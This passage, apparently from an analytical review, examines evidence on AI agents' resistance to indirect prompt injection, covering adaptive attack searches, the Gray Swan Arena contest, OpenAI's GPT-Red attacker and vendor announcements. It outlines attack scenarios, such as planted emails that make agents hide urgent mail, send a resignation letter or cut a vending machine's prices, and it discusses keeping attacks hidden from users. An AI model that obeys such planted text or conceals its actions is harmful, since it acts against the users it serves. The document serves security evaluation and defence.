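| 1 (the known attack, unchanged) | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 133 | 24.4% | not reported |
| 529 | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| 601 | not run | 68.2% |

If every attempt had an independent 10.4 per cent chance of success on every task, the share of tasks broken after 133 attempts would be

$$1-(1-0.104)^{133} \approx 99.99995 \text{ per cent}.$$

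The broad search broke 24.4 per cent of tasks. Some tasks were broken immediately, while others withstood hundreds of attempts. The choice of search mattered as much as the number of attempts. With 529 attempts, the narrow search broke one and a half times as many tasks as the broad one.

The results against Claude Haiku 5.5 were very different. Damianakis and Psounis class it among the frontier models that developers have trained to resist injection. The known attack broke four of the 97 task pairs they sampled. The broad search broke six after up to 529 attempts, and the narrow search also broke six after up to 601. More attempts barely raised the number of successes, as one would expect if training had made successful attacks hard to find and not merely rare on the first try. This is the most encouraging result for a commercial model in these studies, but nobody can say how much of it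 is due to adversarial training without testing a version of Haiku 5.5 that lacks it. A mid-sized open model wrote all the attacks, so a stronger attacker might do better.

Besides limiting the attacker's attempts, a test can limit how many times the attacker plants text during a single task. When Zhang and colleagues raised this second limit, attack success rose against the original Qwen3.5-9B and against two versions trained with other methods. A test that allows only one injection per task may therefore understate the risk to an agent that reads dozens of pages written by strangers.

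### Are these attackers realistic?

A fair objection to these tests is that a stranger who emails someone doesn't get hundreds of tries, a description of the defence and a record of every failure. Damianakis and Psounis concede this about their own test. They call their assumptions deliberately permissive, note that each failed attempt could get the attacker caught, and say that their figures do not estimate real-world risk.

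Nasr and colleagues give the attacker a generous budget because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They don't consider a defence really secure if a cluster of rented processors can break it in a day. This reasoning suits a test of whether a model is immune, but not a test of a developer's weaker claim that training makes attacks harder, which should measure how much effort an attack takes.

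The part of the objection about unlimited queries is fairly weak. The median successful search against Meta SecAlign took 37 queries, and Ma and colleagues' attacker needed six rounds of revision to get past PIGuard. Attackers can also practise on their own accounts before sending anything to a victim.

Knowing the defence helps an attacker, as the MELON results show, but the search did well without that knowledge. Complete access to a model doesn't guarantee a stronger attack either. Hofer and colleagues tried a method that uses Qwen3-4B's parameters directly. It succeeded 24.1 per cent of the time, about half as often as the search that used only the model's responses.

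The objection is stronger when applied to the user's request. In AutoPI, the attacker knows exactly what the user has asked for and can tailor the injected text to it, which a stranger usually can't do. Hofer and colleagues also tested texts that had to work across many requests. Against GPT-5, these succeeded about as often overall as tailored texts, but they never succeeded on travel tasks, which the search for these texts had not covered. A real attacker would probably do worse than AutoPI's figures suggest, though AutoDojo's results show that an attacker's ignorance of the request does little to protect a weaker model.

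Automated tests can also make a defence look stronger than it is, because people sometimes find attacks that programs miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants and 20,000 dollars in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search broke 69 per cent, while the participants together broke all of them. Part of the participants' advantage came from their numbers, since together they had many tries at each scenario and the search had one run. Only three participants attempted all 29, of whom one broke 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search. But companies also face many attackers, and have to worry about the best of them.

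A broad search can miss a weakness that a specialised one would find. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, the model withstood it in only 36 per cent.

### What a failure proves, and what survival proves

Let $r(A)$ be the success rate that an attacker $A$ achieves against a model within some budget, and let $r^{*}$ be the rate the best possible attacker would achieve within the same budget. Then for every attacker anyone tests,

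$$r(A) \;\le\; r^{*}.$$

A test can therefore only set a lower bound on $r^{*}$, the best attacker's success rate. If a search succeeds in 96 per cent of scenarios, $r^{*}$ must be at least 96 per cent. If a search succeeds in none, the lower bound is zero, which adds no information. Nasr and colleagues accordingly say that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

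If adaptive attacks often succeed against a defence, the defence isn't immune, and a low success rate for static attacks was a poor measure of its security. The defence may still be useful. Meta SecAlign made the attacker work harder, and PIGuard stopped some adaptive attacks. An attacker who can break a model may also be unable to do the same damage through a finished product, where permissions or a confirmation request might stop the harmful action.

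When a defence survives an attack, the result is harder to interpret, because the defence may be good or the attacker may be poor. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, on AgentDyn's 560 test cases, with no added defence and ten attempts per case. The attacker could query the models but could not see their parameters. Two established automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, failed every time, so by those tests both models were perfectly robust. Yin and colleagues then took the attacking model they had used with PISmith, which had only 4 billion parameters, and trained it with a better programme. This attacker succeeded in 93.8 per cent of cases against Luna and 45.0 per cent against Terra, although neither target had changed.

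The ten attempts do not include the many queries the attacker needed during training. But it needs that training only once, however many targets it later attacks. Without further training, it also succeeded in 47.3 per cent of cases against GPT-6 Luna, which was not used in its training.

Adaptive tests that developers run on their own defences deserve particular caution, because a developer who wants the defence to work may stop attacking too soon. Ma and colleagues note that researchers broke thirteen image-recognition defences that the designers had already tested against adaptive attacks.

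A model's resistance to attack is better evidence when several unrelated attackers have failed with large budgets. Claude Haiku 5.5 has some evidence of this kind. Damianakis and Psounis ran Yin and colleagues' trained attacker against it with 100 attempts per task pair, and the attacker broke five of the 97 pairs. On Qwen3.6-35B, it had broken 84.1 per cent of pairs within 41 attempts. Another attacker, PIMiner, also broke five pairs on Haiku 5.5. Haiku 5.5 clearly resists these attackers better than the open model does. But Yin and colleagues had trained their attacker against OpenAI's models, not Anthropic's, and the same small attacker model could not break OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna either until it had trained against Luna or a suitable stand-in.

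## Public red-teaming competitions

Several hundred people attacking the same models for prize money will try a wider range of ideas than one automated search. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest published account of such a contest for indirect injection, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The security company Gray Swan ran it for three weeks in late 2025 with 40,000 dollars in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model.

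### How the contest worked

Gray Swan built 41 scenarios with help from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as a mailbox, a shop or a home-automation system, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer by looking at the screen. Each scenario began mid-conversation. The participant could write text in one place that a stranger might control, such as an email, a comment in a file or an advert on a web page. The agent then read that text and had one turn to respond, during which it could call several tools.

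In one scenario, similar to the mail example, a user asks for any urgent emails, and the participant writes what appears to be a marketing message. The attack succeeds if the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Mail agents routinely mark emails as read, and the designers deliberately chose harmful actions like this so that a planted instruction would not stand out as irrelevant to the task.

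The attack also had to stay hidden from the user. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. In 32 scenarios an attack had to pass both checks, while seven used only the program and two only the language model. Requiring concealment is realistic because most users read an agent's reply and not the log of its tool calls.

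Participants saw the models under random names, so they could not single out a particular company. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off any classifiers and filters that normally run alongside their models. The results therefore measure the resistance of the model itself, where the effect of adversarial training should appear.

### One model, several success rates

The published attack success rates range from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are shares of all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging. Participants submitted about a quarter of their attempts, so the overall success rate was 3.2 per cent of attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions.

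Other ways of counting change the picture more. The rates by scenario leave out four scenarios that Gray Swan used in a pilot.

| What is counted | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded and stayed hidden | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts that produced the harmful action, hidden or not | about 2% | about 16% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
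| Successful attacks from the contest that worked when replayed | 2.5% | 45% |

Per attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5. Per scenario, it looks less than three times as vulnerable.

The second row shows how much the concealment rule lowers the published rate. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply passed the second check only 23.7 per cent of the time, so it must have taken the action in roughly $0.5 / 0.237 \approx 2$ per cent of attempts. Someone who has lost a file to an attacker is not much better off if the agent mentions it afterwards. The true rate may be higher still, because the judges scored only submissions, and participants had little reason to submit an attempt if the agent's reply had plainly revealed the attack.

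The third row is the most damaging for Opus 4.5, but it also contains some good news. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against the model, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, the share of scenarios with at least one success would be

$$1-(1-0.005)^{324} \approx 80 \text{ per cent},$$

or about 30 of the 37. The real number was 13. So the model's weaknesses were concentrated in some scenarios, and in the other 24 nobody found a text that worked. Participants may simply have tried harder in some scenarios than in others, which would also produce clustering.

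The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open model from the company Reflection, describes an automated test in which Gray Swan's attacking program had up to 200 tries per scenario. Single injection attempts rarely worked, but the program could still find an injection that worked in most scenarios.

Dziemian (2026) argues in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a summary for Gray Swan, that 0.5 per cent is a serious risk because a deployed agent may read thousands of outside texts a day. This is slightly hasty, because the 0.5 per cent applies to texts that motivated people wrote to hijack an agent whose conversation they could see, and very few of the emails an agent reads are like that. The argument is stronger when applied to attackers, who can reuse a text that works.

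### Successes kept pace with attempts

Against every model, even Opus 4.5, the number of successes rose roughly in a straight line as participants made more attempts, with late attempts working about as often as early ones. Training had therefore not closed the vulnerability. If it had left only a handful of gaps, participants should have used them up and the line should have flattened.

However, the line is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows the number of successful texts rather than the number of separate weaknesses. The researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant could change a few words of a working text and have it counted as another success. For several models the line became steeper after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants were reusing a good strategy they had found. A curve of how many different scenarios had been broken would be a better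 test, but the paper gives only the final total.

The models also stayed the same throughout the contest. The straight line shows that attackers did not run out of texts that worked on these models in three weeks, but not whether training on the 8,648 successful attacks would have made new ones harder to find.

Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies, with about four strategies per attempt. Depending on the strategy, between 1.6 and 4.3 per cent of attempts succeeded, and the rate for most strategies was between 3 and 4 per cent. If a developer trained a model to resist the most successful strategy perfectly, attackers would still have many others that work nearly as well.

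### The entrant with a published training recipe

Meta SecAlign 70B was the only entrant whose adversarial training is openly documented. Attacks succeeded against it more often than against any Claude or GPT model, but less often than against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The number of successful attacks that the researchers saved for replay gives a rough idea of the gap. They kept up to nine for each model in each scenario, for a total of 217 against Meta SecAlign, 163 against GPT-5 and 44 against Opus 4.5. Meta SecAlign had the highest total of the three despite facing fewer scenarios. It cannot process images, so it was not tested on the computer-use tasks. Two other models without image support, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1, had totals of 211 and 253. By this crude measure, Meta SecAlign was about as easy to attack as a general-purpose open model, even though an outage made it unavailable for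 part of the contest.

Meta SecAlign's weaker result does not show that adversarial training is ineffective, because the model differs from the stronger ones in several other ways. Chen and colleagues built it on Llama-3.3-70B, which is older than the other models in the contest. They also trained it on much simpler attacks that involved no tools, whereas participants in the Arena could put an instruction in the middle of a plausible document and ask for something close to what the agent was already doing. Participants could also revise the instruction, and Nasr and colleagues had already shown that an attacker who does so can break this model in almost every scenario.

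Anthropic and OpenAI have had more opportunity to collect realistic attacks, from red teams and from contests like this one. That may well be the main reason for the difference, but nobody outside the companies can check it. The public recipe probably did not help the attackers, because they did not know which model they were facing.

The contest also did not include the original Llama-3.3-70B, which would have been the most useful comparison. Without it, the result doesn't show whether training greatly improved a very weak model or barely helped. The result does confirm that the model's good scores on fixed tests were a poor guide. It also covers only one early training recipe, which SecOPD has since improved on.

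### Which attacks carry over to other models

After the contest, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and on two others that were not in the contest. The attacks succeeded most often against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model (53 per cent), and least often against Opus 4.5 (2.5 per cent).

Attacks that had worked on strong models usually worked on weak ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 saved attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Saved attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded 25 to 64 per cent of the time on the more vulnerable models, but about 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and practically never on Opus 4.5.

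Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on strong models exploit something more basic in how language models follow instructions. They may be right, but there is a more mundane explanation. The attacks on Opus 4.5 come from the minority of scenarios in which anyone managed to break it, and every model may be more vulnerable in those scenarios. Separating the two explanations would require comparing attacks that broke strong models with attacks that broke weak ones in the same scenario.

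Either way, the asymmetry affects how easily attackers can prepare without being noticed. They can practise on a downloaded model in private, as often as they like. If what they learn there doesn't work on a hardened commercial model, they have to practise on the commercial model itself, where the company may notice.

Some attacks did work on models from more than one company. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Adversarial training handles this kind of weakness best, because a developer who has seen the template can train against it. But one participant wrote all of the template's successful versions, which suggests that a contest's findings can depend heavily on who enters.

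The replay also offers a rare comparison between two generations of one company's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell for 45 per cent of the attacks and Gemini 3 Pro for 16 per cent. The test was somewhat unfair to the older model, because 344 of the 2,679 attacks were in the collection precisely because they had worked on it. Suppose that every one of those worked again. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on the remaining attacks would then be

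$$\frac{0.45 \times 2679 - 344}{2679 - 344} \approx 37 \text{ per cent}.$$

Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the same remaining attacks was at most about 18 per cent. So the unfairness explains only part of the gap, and Gemini 3 Pro was at most half as vulnerable to these attacks as the older model.

This test still used old attacks, and Gemini 2.5 had looked much safer against old attacks than against new ones. Gemini 3 Pro may have had a similar gap, and it did far worse in the DTap study.

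### Why the ranking can't be credited to training alone

The paper concludes that robustness depends more on a model's family and training recipe than on its general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8 per cent against Kimi K2. Across all the models, higher GPQA Diamond scores went with slightly lower attack success ($r = -0.31$), but with so few models this correlation could easily be due to chance.

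This is good evidence that ability alone does not make a model robust. It is much weaker evidence about adversarial training, since "training recipe" covers everything a company does to a model. The companies behind the closed models have not published their recipes, and none of them entered the same model with and without adversarial training. Anthropic's low rates could be due to effective adversarial training, or its models could have become better judges of context for some other reason.

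The models also ran under different conditions. Most had their thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it acts, switched off, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had it on. In the replay, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Kimi K2 with thinking (30 per cent) than without it (35 per cent). Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly even with thinking on. The difference in settings complicates the comparison among Anthropic's models, where attacks succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time against Haiku, 1.0 per cent against Sonnet and 0.5 per cent against Opus, because only Haiku had the possible benefit of thinking.

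The 50 most active participants also accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity, so the success rates largely reflect what a few dozen people chose to try. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and the researchers found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. The researchers could run each attack only once. Many saved attacks failed when the researchers replayed them on the same models they had worked on before, so a single run is a noisy measure of whether an attack works.

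Participants knew more than most real attackers would. They could read the conversation before writing the injection, and they knew which tool call they had to produce. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That holds for attackers with less information, but a more skilled attacker with the same information could exceed those rates. The contest did not test attacks that unfold over several turns. Attacks succeeded more often on agents using tools (4.8 per cent) than on coding agents (2.5 per cent), whose scenarios drew on real transcripts. The researchers think those transcripts may have looked more like the models' safety training.

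### Who ran the contest and who can check it

The companies whose models were attacked helped pay for the contest and write the paper, which lists employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as authors. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design. Anthropic's models performed best. Gray Swan also sells red-teaming to these companies.

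None of this shows that the ranking is biased, and the design included safeguards against bias. Participants did not know which model was which, and in most scenarios a program decided whether the harmful action had occurred. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is also so far above Opus 4.5's that small scoring choices are unlikely to explain the difference. But an early say in the design could have affected which kinds of scenarios the contest included, and a company's models may do better on scenarios of the kinds its own red team already uses.

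Gray Swan released the scenarios and the judging system, so anyone can run new attacks on the same tasks. It withheld nearly all of the successful attacks, publishing only 95 that worked on Qwen3 VL and on no closed model. That is a reasonable precaution, but the public can't recompute the rates without the full set.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can check the results because they received the full data. Neither is a complete outsider, since staff from both co-wrote the paper. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* confirms that CAISI contributed to the method of analysis, and presents the differences between models as useful to people choosing one.

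Each company received, for use in training, the attacks on its own models and on the open models. Gray Swan withheld the rest so that later tests would remain informative. A model released after the contest may therefore have been trained on some of the contest's attacks, which is a reason to distrust low attack success rates on fixed benchmarks that draw on such contests.

### Earlier and later rounds

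The Arena had a larger predecessor, the Agent Red-Teaming Challenge of March and April 2025. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants competed for 171,800 dollars in prizes and made 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from 22 models. Of these attempts, 62,000 succeeded. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the results, Zou said that participants broke every agent and that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks transferred between models.

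Attacks succeeded in 3.2 per cent of attempts in the Arena and 3.4 per cent in its predecessor. These similar rates do not show that models made no progress in between, because the contests differed. The earlier one also included direct attacks, in which the participant played a malicious user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on that contest, gives the example of a user who talks a medical assistant into disclosing another patient's records. The Arena added the concealment rule and used different scenarios and models.

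A series of contests with consistent rules could show whether each generation of training makes attacks harder to find. Gray Swan has run enough rounds for such a series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists one in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. But Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists no results from any round after the March paper, so the most detailed public figures are still for models that developers have since replaced.

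The newest contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, began in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Its sponsors are Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that companies have made their models substantially more robust since the first Arena contest in 2024, when a clever participant could usually break the best models within about a day. He also said that attacks on agents now require more technical skill, and that fewer people are both able and willing to attempt them. If so, a falling success rate could partly reflect fewer skilled attackers.

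Fredrikson added that every model on the public platform now runs with its guardrails, and the Beam report describes the new targets as production agent systems. This makes the contest more realistic, so its results should better reflect the risk to users. But the effect of adversarial training will be harder to judge from them, because it is only one part of such a system.

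## Company announcements that hardened models have been deployed

Competitions test the models that companies enter, but the public usually has only the company's word for which model runs in a product. A company's announcement may make five separate claims: that it found attacks, that the attacks were new, that it trained a model on them, that it shipped that model, and that doing so keeps users safe. Evidence for one of these claims is rarely evidence for the next.

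### Five claims in one announcement

| Claim | What would count as evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The mitigation exists | A description of the defence and when the company built it | The company. Users can see some safeguards working, but not training |
| The company trained the model on the attacks it describes | Records of which attacks went into training and which it kept for testing | The company alone |
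| That model now serves users | A version name tied to a product, with dates and the share of users it reaches | The company. Users see only a product name |
| The model resists attacks better | Success rates for the old and new models against the same attackers and attempt budgets | The company. Outsiders can attack the new model but often can't get the old one |
| Users suffer less harm | Counts of successful attacks and losses, before and after, relative to use | The company and the victims, each in part |

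People most often confuse the last two claims. The expected harm from injections over, say, a month is roughly

$$H = n\,q\,p\,u\,d,$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks users give the agent, $q$ the share of tasks in which it meets a planted instruction, $p$ the chance that the model follows it, $u$ the chance that the surrounding safeguards then fail, and $d$ the average damage. Adversarial training lowers $p$. If it halves $p$ and reassured users hand over three times as many tasks, total harm rises by half, although each task is safer than before.

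Even the company can't measure $H$ well, because users may not notice a successful attack and so never report it.

### What OpenAI announced about Atlas

In October 2025, OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Its agent mode let ChatGPT click and type in the user's browser. Within days, Simon Willison asked for a detailed explanation of its defences against prompt injection, because the main one seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent closely (quoted in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI published a fuller account on 22 December, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

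OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent. While reasoning, the attacker tries out planted texts in a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the texts before settling on a final version. OpenAI trains updated agents against these attacks, giving priority to those that currently work.

In one exploit the attacker found, a malicious email in the user's inbox causes the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user asks it to write an out-of-office reply. OpenAI says the attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps.

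There is little reason to doubt that this programme existed, since OpenAI's description is detailed and the exploit is specific. OpenAI says explicitly that it trained a new model on attacks from the programme, but it doesn't say how many attacks it used or whether it kept any aside for testing.

The only evidence that this model reached users is OpenAI's statement that it has "already been rolled out to all ChatGPT Atlas users". OpenAI gives no version name. Its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes list one change to the agent in the 18 December build, a fix for conversation titles, and none in the next build, on 15 January. The model presumably ran on OpenAI's servers and could change without a new browser build, so its absence from the notes isn't suspicious in itself.

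But OpenAI sometimes announced changes in the agent's behaviour in the notes. On 24 February it reported that it had made the agent less "lazy" and more persistent at jobs such as going through hundreds of emails. An agent that reads more email is exposed to more text written by strangers. Users couldn't tell whether the agent still used December's hardened model, a successor that had kept the hardening, or one that had lost some of it.

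OpenAI gives no attack success rate for the old or new model to show that resistance improved. The resignation exploit worked on an earlier agent, but even if the new agent resists it, that is only one attack. The update also strengthened the safeguards around the model, so comparing success rates for the whole product before and after the update would not have isolated the effect of training.

OpenAI is "optimistic" that quick cycles of attack and repair can keep reducing the risk to users. In the same post, it concedes that prompt injection may never be fully solved. It is therefore claiming only that attacks have become rarer or harder to carry out, and it needs numbers to support that claim.

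Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security doubted that the programme addressed the underlying problem. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), he said that red-teaming can catch obvious failures but that agents still lack clear limits on what they may do and whom they should obey. His objection doesn't contradict OpenAI's announcement, because a company can make a model much harder to hijack and still give it too much access.

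### Does private reasoning keep OpenAI ahead?

OpenAI argues that it can find attacks before outsiders do, partly because its attacker can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. When a planted text fails, the attacker can see whether the agent overlooked it, recognised it as an attack, or nearly obeyed it. OpenAI says this access gives its attacker an "asymmetric advantage". It also counts on knowing its own defences and having more computing power than outsiders.

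This is a good reason to expect OpenAI to find attacks faster than an equally skilled outsider with the same budget. It is a weaker reason to expect OpenAI to stay ahead. Let $F_{\text{in}}$ be the kinds of attack the company finds and fixes, and $F_{\text{out}}$ the kinds outsiders find. Staying ahead requires

$$F_{\text{out}} \subseteq F_{\text{in}},$$

and a company can find many more kinds of attack than outsiders do without meeting that condition. OpenAI reports that its attacker discovered strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports. It doesn't report how many strategies from those sources its attacker had missed. It does feed attacks seen in real use into the same programme, but by then somebody has already used them.

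The best evidence for an insider's advantage came seven months later, in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which introduced a stronger automated attacker. On a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, while human attackers broke it in 13 per cent. OpenAI doesn't report how far the two sets of successes overlap. GPT-Red very likely broke some of the scenarios that humans did, since scenarios that are easy for people are probably easy for it too, but the 16 per cent in which it failed could in principle include every human success.

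The advantage may also come less from access to private reasoning than from training and computing power. In another test, GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's tool calls, and then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI mentions no access to the agent's reasoning in that test. An outsider with enough computing power could practise the same way, and Yin and colleagues showed how effective a small attacking model can be with good training.

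SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-Red was also weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and had limited ability with injections hidden in images. The image limitation matters for any agent that looks at web pages. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so access to that reasoning is not exclusive to the companies.

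OpenAI's claims are also hard to check because outsiders can't see the models' reasoning traces. If an outsider's attack on a product fails, the model may have recognised it, a filter may have removed it, or the agent may never have read that far. Only the first would be evidence that training worked, and outsiders often can't tell which happened without the reasoning trace. They also can't repeat OpenAI's own test, because its attacker depends on those traces. If the traces help that attacker a lot, outsiders can infer little from their own failed attacks about what OpenAI could still find.

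### What OpenAI has disclosed since

In March 2026, OpenAI focused more on limiting the damage from successful attacks. It described Safe Url, a safeguard that detects when an agent is about to send information it learned in the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer. Safe Url also covers page visits and bookmarks in Atlas.

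OpenAI added that most of the attempts it knew about to steal information failed because safety training made the model refuse. This is the closest it came to crediting training with protecting users of its products. But it gave no count, and known attempts are a skewed sample because they exclude thefts that nobody noticed.

The GPT-Red announcement in July was much more informative. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models improve against each other, and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. One class of direct attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models. OpenAI also reported that ordinary abilities had not declined and that it had tested for needless refusals. The two models differ in other ways too, so the drop can't all be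 attributed to this training.

OpenAI says it used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.3. It doesn't mention Atlas or give a figure for the model it shipped there in December.

On 3 August, 25 days after releasing the models, OpenAI added GPT-Red's results to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) pointed out that the rates describe attempts in OpenAI's tests, not the chance of a breach in actual use. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included results from an outside tester, Gray Swan.

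Independent observers have also noticed an improvement across the industry. Willison described a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of an agent by email, and all failed. He wrote that companies' training appeared to make attacks much harder, but he still advised against relying on it where an attack could do irreversible damage. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with explicit rules about email in its prompt, so training may not be the only reason the attempts failed.

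Different models can also share a name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT's paying users received a new GPT-5.6 Sol in August, while the coding tool Codex and the product ChatGPT Work kept the July version. The prompt-injection results for the August version cover only known attacks, not GPT-Red's. The claim that "GPT-5.6 Sol" resisted GPT-Red is therefore about a different model from the one that paying users received in ChatGPT under that name.

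Nobody can test the December claim in Atlas anymore. OpenAI scheduled the browser to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, and moved its agent features into other products. The public won't learn how much that update helped unless OpenAI kept the old and new models and publishes a comparison.

### Google's figures stop at the model

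In *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025), Google announced that adversarial training had "significantly enhanced" Gemini 2.5's resistance. This claim was easier to check than OpenAI's because Shi and colleagues had published detailed results from their before-and-after test of that model a month earlier.

Those figures describe a model in a simulated task, but people use Gemini inside Gmail and Google Docs with other safeguards around it. Google didn't say how often attacks succeed against Gemini with those safeguards in place. The only percentage in the announcement, that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection.

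Google wrote that it had built classifiers to detect malicious instructions and was still "in the process of rolling out" the models, so a given user might not have had them yet.

Users can observe some of Google's other safeguards. Gemini puts a notice where it has removed a suspicious link, asks for confirmation before deleting calendar events, and shows a banner when a defence has blocked something in a file. It also doesn't display images from outside addresses, which anyone can check with a harmless picture. Adversarial training leaves no such sign, so a user who sees Gemini ignore a planted instruction can't tell whether the training was the reason.

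In April 2026 Gavish wrote that hardening had reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine work. He did not give the rate before or after hardening, though Google had a system for producing such figures. The system simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Workspace applications, with and without a given defence, to get what he calls "before and after" metrics.

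Even if Google published these, readers would still need to know where the attacks came from. Gavish explains that Google collects known vulnerabilities, generates variants of them, and splits the results into training and test sets. Such a test is closer to replaying old attacks than to searching for new ones, and replaying old attacks had made Gemini 2.5 look more robust than it was.

Google also reports that it raised its production of synthetic attack data by 75 per cent. This figure measures effort rather than resistance to attacks, since a larger collection may consist largely of repeats, as Zorz (2026) warned in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

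### Microsoft relies on other defences

In July 2025 Microsoft described its defenses in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*. One of the main ones, Spotlighting, marks or encodes outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's words. Another, Prompt Shields, is a separate classifier that Microsoft trained on known injections. In it, Microsoft doesn't claim to have trained the models behind its Copilot assistants on such attacks.

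Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Spotlighting and Prompt Shields are probabilistic, and by this definition adversarial training is too. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible. When researcher Johann Rehberger showed that planted text could make an assistant leak data through the web address of an image, Microsoft blocked that route altogether. The company says it designs its products so that customers are not harmed even if an injection succeeds.

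This makes some of Microsoft's claims easier to check. Customers can buy Prompt Shields and attack it themselves, and researchers can test whether a blocked route is still blocked. But Microsoft gives no success rates for Copilot either. Its guarantee for one route doesn't cover the others, and where users must approve an action, the protection depends on how carefully they check it. Microsoft's account also isn't evidence for or against adversarial training, because it contains no result for a hardened model.

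### How much secrecy protects users

Of these companies, OpenAI gives the clearest reason for withholding something. It keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use the skills OpenAI trained into it. That is a good reason, since a released copy would let anyone generate attacks on every company's agents.

OpenAI gave no reason for leaving out the Atlas success rates, though it promised to share what it could. A company might say that its defences change too fast for a published figure to stay accurate. Google's do change quickly. Gavish describes blocking new attacks through configuration updates, without waiting to retrain a model. But such reasons justify withholding some facts much better than others.

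| Fact | Would publishing it help an attacker? | Has a company published it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, product and dates | Barely, as attackers can test the product anyway | OpenAI, for the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Success rates before and after, with the attempt budget | Slightly, by showing which products are weak | Google for Gemini 2.5, without naming a figure for Workspace |
| Effect on ordinary tasks and needless refusals | No | OpenAI and Google, in general terms |
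| Broad kinds of attack used in training | Slightly | OpenAI, for one class |
| Text of old attacks | Somewhat, as they may work on other models | OpenAI, for one example, and Microsoft, for a contest |
| Text of attacks that still work | Yes | Not in these announcements |
| Exact filter rules | Yes, until the company changes them | Not in these announcements |
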